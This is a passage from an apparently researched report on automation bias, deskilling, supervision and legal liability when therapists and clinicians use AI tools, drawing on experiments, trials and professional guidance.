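Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, warned 24 students that a diagnostic program might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the program missed two out of ten faults during training. In a later test, it raised nine correct alarms and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed faults.

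The practice made no difference when the program gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test. Overall, 74% of the students followed the diagnosis, in roughly equal numbers from the two groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when the program was silent.

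People seem to learn only about the kind of failure they have practised with. A therapist who has corrected invented sentences in 20 practice notes may still assume that a client is well because no alert has come. Her course should include missing alerts and remarks left out of notes as well as false statements, and her instructors shouldn't treat success with one as evidence of skill with the others.

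The students who had only received a warning did learn from experience. When the program missed another fault, 22% of them overlooked it, about the same as in the trained group. But a clinic can't rely on this kind of learning, because the first mistake would harm a client.

A larger experiment found that practice with wrong diagnoses can also protect people from following them. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 students who had practised for hours and knew that they should always cross-check the program. The program gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave all of them one at the end. Two of the 44 students who had already seen it fail followed the final diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%).

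We can't tell how long this protection lasts. Among students who saw five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, six of the 22 with no earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with none of the 22 with an earlier failure. Among those who saw 20 correct diagnoses first, three of the 22 with no earlier failure followed it, as did two of the 22 with an earlier failure. These groups are too small to prove that the benefit faded, but most of it came from the shorter sessions. Even the longer sessions lasted only about two hours, while a clinician might use an accurate tool for weeks between errors.

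In this experiment's longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, without taking measurably longer. However, their trust in the program fell sharply and stayed below the other group's for most of the session, even though the program was by then giving correct diagnoses. A clinician who reacted this way to a good tool could start rejecting correct suggestions.

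The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In both Berlin experiments, practice reduced errors, but some students who had practised still made them. These results are consistent with the review's conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". A service should therefore expect some errors even after a good course and keep other safeguards in place.

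Medical schools have begun to try similar exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. A full test for clinicians would compare a lecture alone with a lecture plus practice cases containing deliberate errors, then retest both groups months later with new errors.

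It might also help to teach clinicians which cases a tool tends to get wrong. The Berlin students could trust one function of a program while doubting another, so people don't have to trust or distrust a tool as a whole. Qazi's remark about the access trial suggests that physicians could be taught that GPT-4o tends to miss red flags and personal circumstances, and could then look for those first. The trial didn't test whether such teaching would improve their overrides, and the pattern may not hold for newer models.

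### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy recommends that psychologists reason independently before they consult a model. The best recent test of this order is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The trial used GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a physician. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis of each case before giving their own, and the others saw it afterwards. In both groups, the AI then produced a table of where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

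Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians who judged first had scored 75% before they saw the AI's answer, so both orders seem to help. That group also had a second look at each case, which may account for some of its gain. On the choice of a final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

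So judging first didn't improve these physicians' scores and may have lowered them slightly. But the trial was a poor test of whether judging first protects against wrong advice, which is its main purpose. Everett and colleagues didn't plant any errors, and the AI alone scored 87%. A physician gains by following an adviser that good. Judging first could still help with a weaker tool, although it wasn't enough to protect participants in the Swedish ear study.

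Judging first also takes time. Physicians who did so spent 688 seconds on a case, compared with 631 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. After Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. At that rate, a clinician who looked at eight suggestions a day would spend about 12 extra minutes. All six excluded participants were in the group that had to judge first, and some had pasted in the case without their own answers. Busy therapists would probably skip the step too if nobody expected to see the result.

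The trial does support keeping that first judgement out of the chat. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when it had been given them, and in 3% when it had not. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, so a physician who took its agreement as a second opinion was often getting her own diagnoses repeated back to her.

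These results also weaken the argument that training explains the large gain in Pakistan. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, who had found no significant benefit. Physicians in the Everett trial improved by 7 to 10 points, although 22 of the 70 had rarely or never used generative AI. Everett and colleagues credit the redesigned program. Comparisons between trials are never conclusive, but a clinic that can afford only one change might gain as much from improving the software as from sending everyone on a 20-hour course.

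### Making people pause

A program can also make clinicians stop before they accept a suggestion, for example by disabling the "accept" button for 15 seconds or asking for one reason the suggestion could be wrong. There is little direct evidence on how this affects clinicians' decisions about AI advice. In the simulated psychology program, an extra confirmation step made acceptance more common. In the neurology clinics, a pop-up window led to far more suicide risk assessments than a passive warning. But the pop-up reminded clinicians to do something they might have forgotten, which is easier than getting them to doubt an answer they already have.

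The Berlin experiments suggest that time alone isn't enough. Of the 11 students in the study by Reichenbach and colleagues who followed the last wrong diagnosis, six had not opened every reading they needed. The other five had, but four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw. At the end of a long day, a therapist thinking about her next client could read a transcript without taking it in.

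It may help to ask the therapist a question that she can answer only by looking at the evidence. "Are you sure?" is easier to answer without looking. When a draft note states that a client denied suicidal thoughts, the program could instead ask her to select the sentence in the transcript where he said so. If no such sentence exists, she'll find out.

A 15-second pause on each of 40 suggestions a day adds up to ten minutes, and people soon learn to click through a step that appears every time. Pauses make most sense for statements about danger, medication and diagnosis. A clinic should also count how often staff change a correct suggestion after a pause, because people who are asked for reasons against the AI's answer will sometimes abandon a good one.

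### Explanations

Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy when an AI's predictions were systematically biased. Many developers hope that explanations will make AI safer by helping clinicians notice when its reasons don't fit the patient and reject the advice. In the study, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw the biased predictions alone and to 63.9% when they also saw explanations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

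Later work hasn't been much more encouraging. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Detailed explanations seem to have increased such trust in the antidepressant study by Jacobs and colleagues. When a recommendation comes with a reason, a clinician has to do more work to reject it, and she may assume the conclusion is accurate because the details are.

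According to the same review, people defer to AI more when its output is hard to check. This suggests distinguishing explanations that only support an answer from those that help the clinician test it. Suppose a program rates a client as low risk and explains that he attends regularly, has a supportive family and has never attempted suicide. All three statements may be true, but they make the rating more convincing without helping the counsellor find what is missing. If the program instead lists the records it used and when it last updated the score, she can see at once that it didn't include what he said ten minutes ago.

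The table that Everett and colleagues' program produced was closer to the second kind. It listed evidence for and against each diagnosis and showed whether the physician, the AI or both had suggested it. Physicians using the whole system did well, but the trial didn't test the table separately. Clinicians may also struggle to find time to read the table between back-to-back sessions. In an editorial on the study by Jabbour and colleagues, Khera and colleagues warned that the time pressure many clinicians face would probably make errors from automation bias worse.

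### Why a test of six cases may not predict months of use

Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. A physician in such a trial has all the facts from the start, knows her answers will be marked and has no other patients waiting. A therapist has to draw the facts out of a conversation. Sánchez cautions that the AI in the mammography experiment was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they use a working product.

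The number of cases matters as well. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, over half of them in medicine. Only 51 considered that people might change how they use a tool as they gain experience with it. Their formal method covers tools that recommend one decision and don't change during the trial. Language models often meet neither condition, but they argue that the same ideas apply.

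They separate what happens when someone first uses a tool from what happens later:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect compares a clinician's first decision with the tool to a decision by someone who has never had it. The habituation effect compares a clinician who has used the tool all along with one who is using it for the first time. Suppose counsellors make the right decision in 70% of cases without a tool, in 80% on the first day they use it and in 74% after three months. The immediate effect is a gain of 10 points, the habituation effect is a loss of 6, and the total effect is a gain of 4. A one-day test would have made the tool look more than twice as useful as it was. (Wang and Baiocchi define a further effect, for what happens when a clinician who is used to the tool loses it.)

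Wang and Baiocchi describe three ways in which clinicians' behaviour might change as they get used to a tool. They might accept more wrong advice because the tool is usually right, ignore more of its warnings because so many are false, or learn which suggestions to trust. The first two would make a one-day test too optimistic, and the third would make it too pessimistic. A six-case trial cannot show which of these would happen in a particular clinic.

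Planted errors add to the uncertainty. In the wrong-advice trial, half of the suggestions one group received were faulty. Physicians who noticed an early error may have become more suspicious of the rest, as the Berlin students did. At work, a therapist might read 30 accurate notes in a row and barely glance at the next. The trial could therefore underestimate how often experienced users miss errors. It could also overestimate how often they do, because therapists who use a scribe every day may learn which errors it tends to make.

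Measures against these errors can also lose their effect over time. People may pay less attention to a red light, or to a prompt to find the sentence in the transcript, after the first few times they see it. The 7.6-point gain in the traffic-light trial comes from a single session, so it shows the light's immediate effect but little about whether that effect lasts. Most of the results above have the same limitation. Only the Berlin experiments followed people through a run of correct advice, and they did so for hours rather than months.

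Researchers sometimes switch the tool on and off at random from one case to the next, so that each clinician serves as her own comparison. This can bias the comparison and hide the problem, because what she learns from the cases with AI may change how she handles the cases without it. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some clinicians have the tool throughout, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times.

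A service with 40 therapists could use this design when it introduces an AI scribe. Eight might use it from the start, eight might wait until the end, and the others could start or stop using it in different months. The researchers couldn't plant errors in real clients' records, but with the clients' consent, they could compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings each month and count the mistakes the therapists had missed.

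## Supervision and the preservation of clinical skill

A therapist is more likely to catch mistakes in an AI-drafted note if she could have written it herself. She has learned to ask about drinking, so she notices when a treatment plan ignores a client's drinking. She doubts a "low risk" label because she has met clients who seemed safe and weren't. If AI tools weaken these skills, or keep trainees from acquiring them, clinicians will become less able to override the tools they depend on.

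### Losing a skill and never learning it

The word "deskilling" often covers both losing a skill and never acquiring it. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill the clinician already had, and "never-skilling" for the failure to develop an essential one. It adds "mis-skilling", in which an AI's errors or biases reinforce the wrong behaviour.

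An experienced therapist who has used an AI scribe for two years may be out of practice at writing notes, but she remembers what a good note contains, whereas a trainee who has only ever corrected AI drafts has no such memory. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychiatric Training* (Muhammad, Sharp and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that novices haven't yet developed an independent standard for judging what an AI produces. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios.

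Therapists develop much of this standard by writing notes and case formulations. A case formulation explains how a client's problems arose, what keeps them going and what might help. Gavazzi (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Competence* that writing even a routine progress note makes a psychologist organise her observations and spell out her decisions. A trainee who has to write down why she asked a grieving client about his sleep, and not about the funeral, may find that she doesn't know. She can then take the question to supervision, but if an AI scribe writes the note, she may never think to ask it.

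Gavazzi also describes an invented psychologist, Dr. Mendez, who at first asks a language model for an occasional suggestion. Over time Dr. Mendez consults it earlier and earlier, until the model supplies the first analysis and Dr. Mendez only revises it. The notes still look competent, and the clients may notice nothing. This is plausible, but nobody could detect the loss of skill from the records, so someone would have to test Dr. Mendez without the model.

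### Measured in colonoscopy, predicted in therapy

The best-known test of this kind comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland that had introduced such a tool. Doctors there still did some procedures without it, so the researchers compared unassisted procedures from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after.

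The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the AI caused the drop. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer. The drop persisted after statistical adjustment, but adjustment only accounts for recorded differences. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully when the AI was off. Three months is too short to show whether the change lasted.

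A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of procedures before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The first and last figures were about equal once the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors. The rate for the six experienced doctors changed little (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%).

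Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who no longer had the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. A loss of vigilance might therefore be real but temporary. The Norwegian study also can't rule out a decline among the experienced doctors, because the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. And since the AI didn't improve these doctors' results, they may not have relied on it enough for their unaided performance to decline.

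The trial can't rule out never-skilling either. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first phase and the last, and might have improved more without the AI. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with similar doctors who had trained without it.

The warnings about therapy are mostly predictions. Gavazzi relies on a fictional psychologist and on research about automation and human–AI collaboration. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy warns that trainees who regularly outsource formulations to AI may not develop the skill, but notes a lack of published outcome studies on using AI for formulation in supervision. Colonoscopy is a poor guide to the size of the risk in therapy, because a formulation takes hours of listening and revision rather than the moment's attention needed to spot a polyp.

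A service could measure whether using an AI tool weakens therapists' clinical skills. Therapists would watch a recorded session and write a formulation without help, once before the service introduces the tool and again six months later. Raters would score the formulations without knowing when each was written, and therapists still waiting for the tool would serve as the comparison group. For trainees, the service would compare two groups at the same point in training, one taught with AI and one without.

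### How a supervisor can question AI-assisted work

Abdulnour and colleagues propose a method called DEFT-AI for supervising a learner who has used AI. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides from a US health system, breaks it into five steps:

1. Diagnosis: the supervisor asks for the learner's own reasoning and the questions she put to the AI, to separate her thinking from its output. AAAAI (2026), the American academy of allergy specialists, advises having the learner think aloud at this point.
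2. Evidence: the supervisor asks what supports the conclusion and what counts against it, and whether the learner read the sources the AI cited.
3. Feedback: the learner works out where her reasoning differed from the AI's, and which of them was right.
4. Teaching: the supervisor teaches clinical reasoning and the use of AI together, and names the skill involved.
5. AI recommendation: the supervisor advises the learner on using AI safely from then on.

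UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* presents its method as a way to prevent deskilling. A trial could show this only by testing learners' work without AI, because discussions in supervision could improve while learners' independent skill stayed the same.

The same article describes two ways of working with AI, according to OncoDaily's *Diego Díaz García Highlights NEJM Paper on AI in Clinical Education*. A "cyborg" works with the AI throughout a task, while a "centaur" divides the tasks and oversees the AI's share. A trainee who writes a formulation sentence by sentence with a chatbot is working as a cyborg. If she writes it herself and asks the chatbot to find relevant guidelines, she is working as a centaur, and her supervisor can judge her skills much more easily.

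The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy lists five AI competencies for supervisors. The first, critical appraisal, means judging when, why and for whom to trust an AI's recommendation. The second is prompting. A supervisor should show trainees her prompts and explain how she judged the answers, because trainees may learn to hide their own AI use if she keeps hers private.

The third competency concerns parallel process, in which a pattern from therapy repeats in supervision. The society's work group raises the possibility, which it says needs research, that a client may defer to a trainee while the supervisor defers to the AI, each without much thought. It suggests asking what the AI assumed, what it left out and how its answer fits what the trainee knows about the client. Supervisors should also question trainees who automatically dismiss AI, which the work group regards as a form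 of avoidance.

The fourth is data privacy, including checking that a tool is approved before a trainee enters client material. The fifth is setting ethical boundaries, preferably in the written supervision agreement. The agreement might allow a trainee to use AI to draft letters but not to diagnose. It should also require her to ask her supervisor, rather than a chatbot, when she is unsure about a client.

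### One supervision session

In this invented example, a counselling trainee named Hannah brings her supervisor, Ruth, a formulation written by the clinic's approved chatbot. Hannah's client is a 31-year-old teacher who has stopped going to Sunday lunch at her mother's house because she panics on the way. The formulation attributes this to social anxiety, a fear of being judged that persists because she stays away. It recommends a gradual return to the lunches.

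Ruth turns the page face down. "Before we read it, what did you think was going on?"

Hannah says she had thought of social anxiety too. Ruth asks what she typed, and Hannah admits that she asked for a formulation "for a client with social anxiety".

"Then it got that from you," Ruth says. Hannah had taken it as a second opinion.

Ruth asks what fits the idea. Hannah mentions the panic, the blushing and the missed lunches. Ruth asks what doesn't fit, and Hannah has to think. "She teaches teenagers all day. And she gave a speech at a wedding last month and loved it." The speech was in the notes Hannah entered, but the formulation leaves it out.

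"Did you notice anything in the room that you didn't write down?"

"When I asked who goes to the lunches, she listed people quickly, then stopped before she got to her stepfather. I wondered about it on the bus home, but the formulation looked so finished that I let it go."

Ruth presents the stepfather as only a possible explanation. "She could be frightened of him, they could have argued about money, or it could mean nothing. How would you find out?" Hannah suggests asking the client to describe a typical lunch from arriving to leaving, and to say whether there is anyone she would rather not see. Ruth agrees and asks Hannah to hold off on the gradual return because they don't yet know whether the house is safe for the client.

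Then they read the page together. It suggests that the client may rehearse conversations in the car, which could make the panic worse. Hannah hadn't thought of that, and Ruth tells her to ask about it. For next week, Hannah will write half a page of her own first. Then she'll give the chatbot the facts without a diagnosis, ask what else could explain them, and bring both versions.

Hannah had already noticed the most important detail, but she needed help to take it seriously. If Ruth had just corrected the formulation, Hannah would have replaced the chatbot's answer with her supervisor's and learned little about making her own. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends that trainees justify and revise an AI's formulation with evidence from the case, then connect it to their choice of treatment.

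### Simulated patients and AI feedback

AI can also help trainees build skill. Supervisors often depend on a trainee's own account of a session, which may leave out the parts that went badly, and few have time to review many recordings. An AI can comment on every reply in a practice conversation. Human supervision is also not proven to be the best method, and da Silva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which its effect on clients' symptoms was small and not statistically significant.

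da Silva and colleagues reviewed 73 sources on AI in supervision and training, published from 2008 to 2026. They covered simulated patients, automated scoring of trainees, feedback for supervision, and analysis of training data. Many of the sources weren't tests of whether trainees improved, and the review didn't formally grade their quality. Its most useful contribution is to separate confidence from competence. In one trial outside the AI literature, therapists learning a trauma treatment became more confident, but their confidence was unrelated to independent ratings of their competence. Confidence can also fall for a good reason, such as realising that a case is more complicated than it first seemed.

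One experiment in the review measured what people did after the AI help stopped. Tanana and colleagues randomly assigned 151 non-therapists to practise with a chatbot client, with or without AI feedback. The feedback group used reflections, which restate what the client has said or seems to feel, at a rate 91% higher than the comparison group, and still 76% higher after the feedback stopped. This counts against the idea that any help from AI leaves people dependent on it. But the result concerns one simple behaviour, scored by software, and the AI commented on people's replies instead of writing them.

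Practising with simulated patients doesn't seem to be enough without feedback. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) randomised 94 novice counsellors to practise by text with AI patients, with or without AI feedback on their replies. The study took 75 minutes. The feedback came from a model trained on experts' comments, and the counsellors saw it only after sending a reply. The table shows each group's change in standard deviations.

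| Skill | Practice with feedback | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reflections and questions | Improved by 0.32 to 0.39 | No significant improvement |
| Empathy | Rose by 0.23 (not significant) | Fell by 0.52 |
| Giving suggestions (less is better here) | Fell by 0.28 (not significant) | Fell by 0.39 |

The groups differed most clearly in empathy, where counsellors who received feedback did better by 0.72 standard deviations. Louie and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the decline in empathy among those without feedback. The AI patients reacted sceptically to suggestions, so the counsellors made fewer of them. But the patients responded in much the same way whether or not a reply was empathetic, so the counsellors had no reason to keep trying to be empathetic. This mis-skilling came from a weakness in the simulation, not from false information.

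The experiment supports adding feedback to simulated practice. It doesn't show that AI feedback is as good as a human supervisor's, because no group received feedback from a supervisor. AI classifiers also scored the transcripts, and da Silva and colleagues warn that when AI both trains and scores people, they may partly be learning what the AI scores highly. Better performance in text practice also doesn't guarantee better work with a client who is sitting in silence.

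AI feedback can also be wrong. In another study in the review, 15% of real-time comments were not even partly correct, yet 87% of participants found the feedback helpful. Trainees may be unable to tell which comments to ignore, so a supervisor should regularly read a sample of them.

Human feedback seems to matter most when the work is difficult. Muhammad and colleagues describe a trial with 129 first-year medical students in which chatbot and expert feedback led to similar reasoning scores overall, but expert feedback led to higher scores on complicated cases. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes a small study in which Gestalt therapy trainees rated feedback without knowing its source. They preferred a specially prompted ChatGPT on some measures, but rated the human supervisor higher at constructively identifying what to improve. Both results suggest using AI for routine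 practice and saving supervisors' time for harder cases and weaknesses a trainee would prefer not to discuss.

### When trainees should get the tools

Muhammad and colleagues propose that psychiatric trainees learn to interview, observe and diagnose before they rely on AI with patients. Trainees would get access to AI in stages and complete their own assessments before seeing the AI's.

| Year of residency | Main focus | Use of AI |
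|---|---|---|
| First | Independent interviewing, privacy and bias | Learning tasks with de-identified material, after the trainee has done her own interview, mental state examination and list of possible diagnoses |
| Second | Critiquing AI output, medication and documentation | Supervised exercises, with sources checked and a teacher's review |
| Third | Psychotherapy, child psychiatry and decision support | Supervised use in clinical work once the trainee has shown competence |
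| Fourth | Leadership, research and governance | Monitored use in clinical work; the trainee also audits errors and supervises juniors |

The years in the plan are only a guide, because Muhammad and colleagues want progress to depend on performance. They base the plan on professional guidance and their own judgement, not on a trial. Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer didn't raise physicians' scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues, but here the purpose is to give trainees practice, which they get even when the AI's answer is better than theirs.

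The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy similarly suggests that programmes delay AI scribes until trainees can write adequate notes themselves. A counselling course might require ten notes in a row that a supervisor accepts without major corrections. The number is arbitrary, but a fixed standard is fairer than a supervisor's general impression.

One objection is that withholding tools leaves trainees unready for work. A counsellor who doesn't use an AI scribe until her first job, with a full caseload and less supervision, will have to learn to check it when she has the least time. A ban may also fail. Ochsner warns in its slides that when supervisors don't model AI use, residents use it badly and in private. Clients may get worse care, too, while trainees learn without the tools. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in more patients when they had AI. If a tool helped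 trainee therapists as much, withholding it would deny that benefit to their current clients.

Staged access answers much of this objection because it delays trainees' reliance on AI but still lets them work with it early. First-year trainees can look for errors in AI-written notes about fictional clients long before they use an AI scribe. If a tool improves decisions, trainees can record their own assessments and then look at the AI's before choosing a plan, so clients still benefit.

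Notes are harder, because writing them takes time that an AI scribe would save. If a note takes ten minutes and a trainee sees 15 clients a week, she'll spend two and a half hours a week on notes. That is reasonable while she is learning, but hard to justify for years. Once she has shown she can write them, she could write every fifth note herself, which would take half an hour a week and give her supervisor a regular sample of her unaided work.

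## Who is responsible, and what rules require

A clinician who signs an AI-drafted note is responsible for its contents. But her employer chose the tool and decided how much time she has to check its notes, and a vendor built it. Suppose the client who had been counting his tablets takes an overdose that night. The AI scribe left out his remark, the counsellor signed the note without noticing, and the clinic had known for a month that the scribe tended to omit things said late in a session. All three contributed, but a court or licensing board may not divide the blame in proportion to their contributions.

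### How responsibility is divided

According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), courts in the US and Germany ask much the same questions in malpractice cases: whether the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, whether she breached it, and whether the breach caused the injury. To decide whether she breached it, a court considers what a competent practitioner would have done in the same circumstances. In the counsellor's case, the court would ask whether a careful colleague would have noticed the gap in the note and rung the client.

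In many legal systems, an employer is liable for its staff's negligence and can also be at fault itself, for example if it keeps using an AI scribe it knows is faulty. A vendor may be liable for a defective product, though its contract may make the clinic responsible for all the checking.

*Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment* comes from ASPPB, the association of psychology licensing boards in the US and Canada. In it, Alex Siegel, a psychologist and attorney, warns that practitioners may be held responsible even when another company supplies the technology. He adds that some states make mental health professionals responsible for their use of AI and shield the platforms from liability. Clinicians disagree about what is fair. In a survey of European radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility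 when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### How jurors judge following and overriding

Legal scholars worried that the law would push clinicians to reject good AI advice. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the argument that, because courts favour the usual standard of care, a physician who fears a lawsuit may reject an unusual recommendation even when it is better.

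Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on US adults who could serve as jurors. Each read one version of a case in which an AI advised giving a woman with ovarian cancer either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times higher. The physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

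| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

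(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. So a physician who rejected unusual advice and gave normal care was no safer than one who accepted it. In 2023, following the AI raised the rating by only 0.42 points among US adults, about a third as much. Tacconelli and colleagues treat this as a successful replication, and the four choices did rank in the same order, but the advice evidently had less effect. People may have become more sceptical of AI, or the two samples may have differed.

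These ratings are limited evidence of how a court would rule, because participants heard no expert witnesses and all judged the same cancer case. The researchers also excluded about a third of the 2020 participants and nearly half of the US adults in 2023, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. Tobia and colleagues add that a physician's legal risk depends on whether the patient is harmed. A physician who is sure that the AI's advice is dangerous therefore has little reason to follow it for legal protection.

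A second group of researchers studied what happens when a clinician misses something that an AI has found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case where the radiologist missed a brain bleed, a little over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

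A clinician can be blamed for agreeing with an AI or for overriding it. Half the participants held the radiologist liable when he and the AI both missed the bleed, and far more did when he disagreed with an AI that was right. When participants learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong, the share who held him liable for the bleed both had missed fell from a half to a third.

The same finding could matter after a missed alert in a mental health clinic. A jury would see the one alert that turned out to be right, without the many false ones that came before it. A clinic that has measured its false alarm rate could explain why the therapist doubted the alert, but it would still have to explain why nobody made a five-minute phone call.

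How the radiologist worked also affected how people judged him. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, again about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% said he had failed in his duty of care. When he read it both before and after seeing the flag, 53% said so, even though he had missed the bleed twice. The second version changed both the number and timing of the readings, so we can't tell which made the difference.

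Therapists who record their own view before opening the AI's answer might benefit in the same way. This could protect them more than their clients, since judging first didn't improve physicians' scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues. A second reading does take longer, as Michael Bernstein, who led the juror research, acknowledged to AJMC (2026).

Fear of blame can also change care. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, argues that radiologists have strong reasons not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients. Readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* likewise found it hard, for legal reasons, not to follow up what the AI had marked. In mental health, a psychiatrist might similarly admit a patient because of a "high risk" label she doesn't believe. No juror study has yet tested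 such a case, or any case involving a therapist or social worker.

### What professional bodies ask for

Much of the guidance therapists receive from professional bodies is advisory, even when it uses the word "must". It can still have legal weight, because a court or board may use it to determine what a careful practitioner does.

The Australian Psychological Society (APS) explains its practice guidelines for members in the article *Using AI in psychological practice*. Under these guidelines, psychologists remain fully responsible for their services, including anything an AI tool produces. They need written consent before using AI that handles client data, influences clinical decisions or adds to the record. Consent to "AI" in general is not enough, and a client who agrees to an AI scribe has not agreed to a digital mood diary. A tool should improve clients' outcomes or at least not worsen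 them, and saving time alone does not justify using it.

Gemma Sharp, the guidelines' lead expert, says clients are often almost too willing to consent, so the psychologist may have to slow the conversation down. She also worries that some scribes now suggest next steps for the client, and that tired clinicians may paste the output into the record without reading it. Under the guidelines, psychologists should review and audit their tools regularly. Australia's Privacy Act is binding law and governs how they store the records.

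ASPPB's article is less formal still, presenting the views of three psychologists and setting no requirements. Siegel recommends documenting how one chose and used a product, and asking clients' permission. He also reports that many boards worry about having to write rules on AI because they don't think they know enough about it. Ian Nicholson, a Canadian psychologist, argues that detailed rules would soon be out of date and that regulators may do better with broad principles. But a therapist can't determine from broad principles whether skimming a note counts as reviewing it.

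Kansas's Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board hosts a more detailed guidance letter on its website, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025). For Kansas therapists, it is useful advice, not a Kansas regulation. It covers clinical social workers and counsellors as well as psychologists, and it divides responsibility among health organisations, clinicians and AI providers.

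Under the Utah letter, therapists should thoroughly review AI-generated text before it enters a record, check tools more often where the risk is higher, and plan for outages. They should also treat AI-generated diagnoses with reasonable doubt. In the letter's example, a program trained on many records of women aged 20 to 40 with postnatal depression might suggest that diagnosis for a 28-year-old who has never been pregnant.

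### What the law requires

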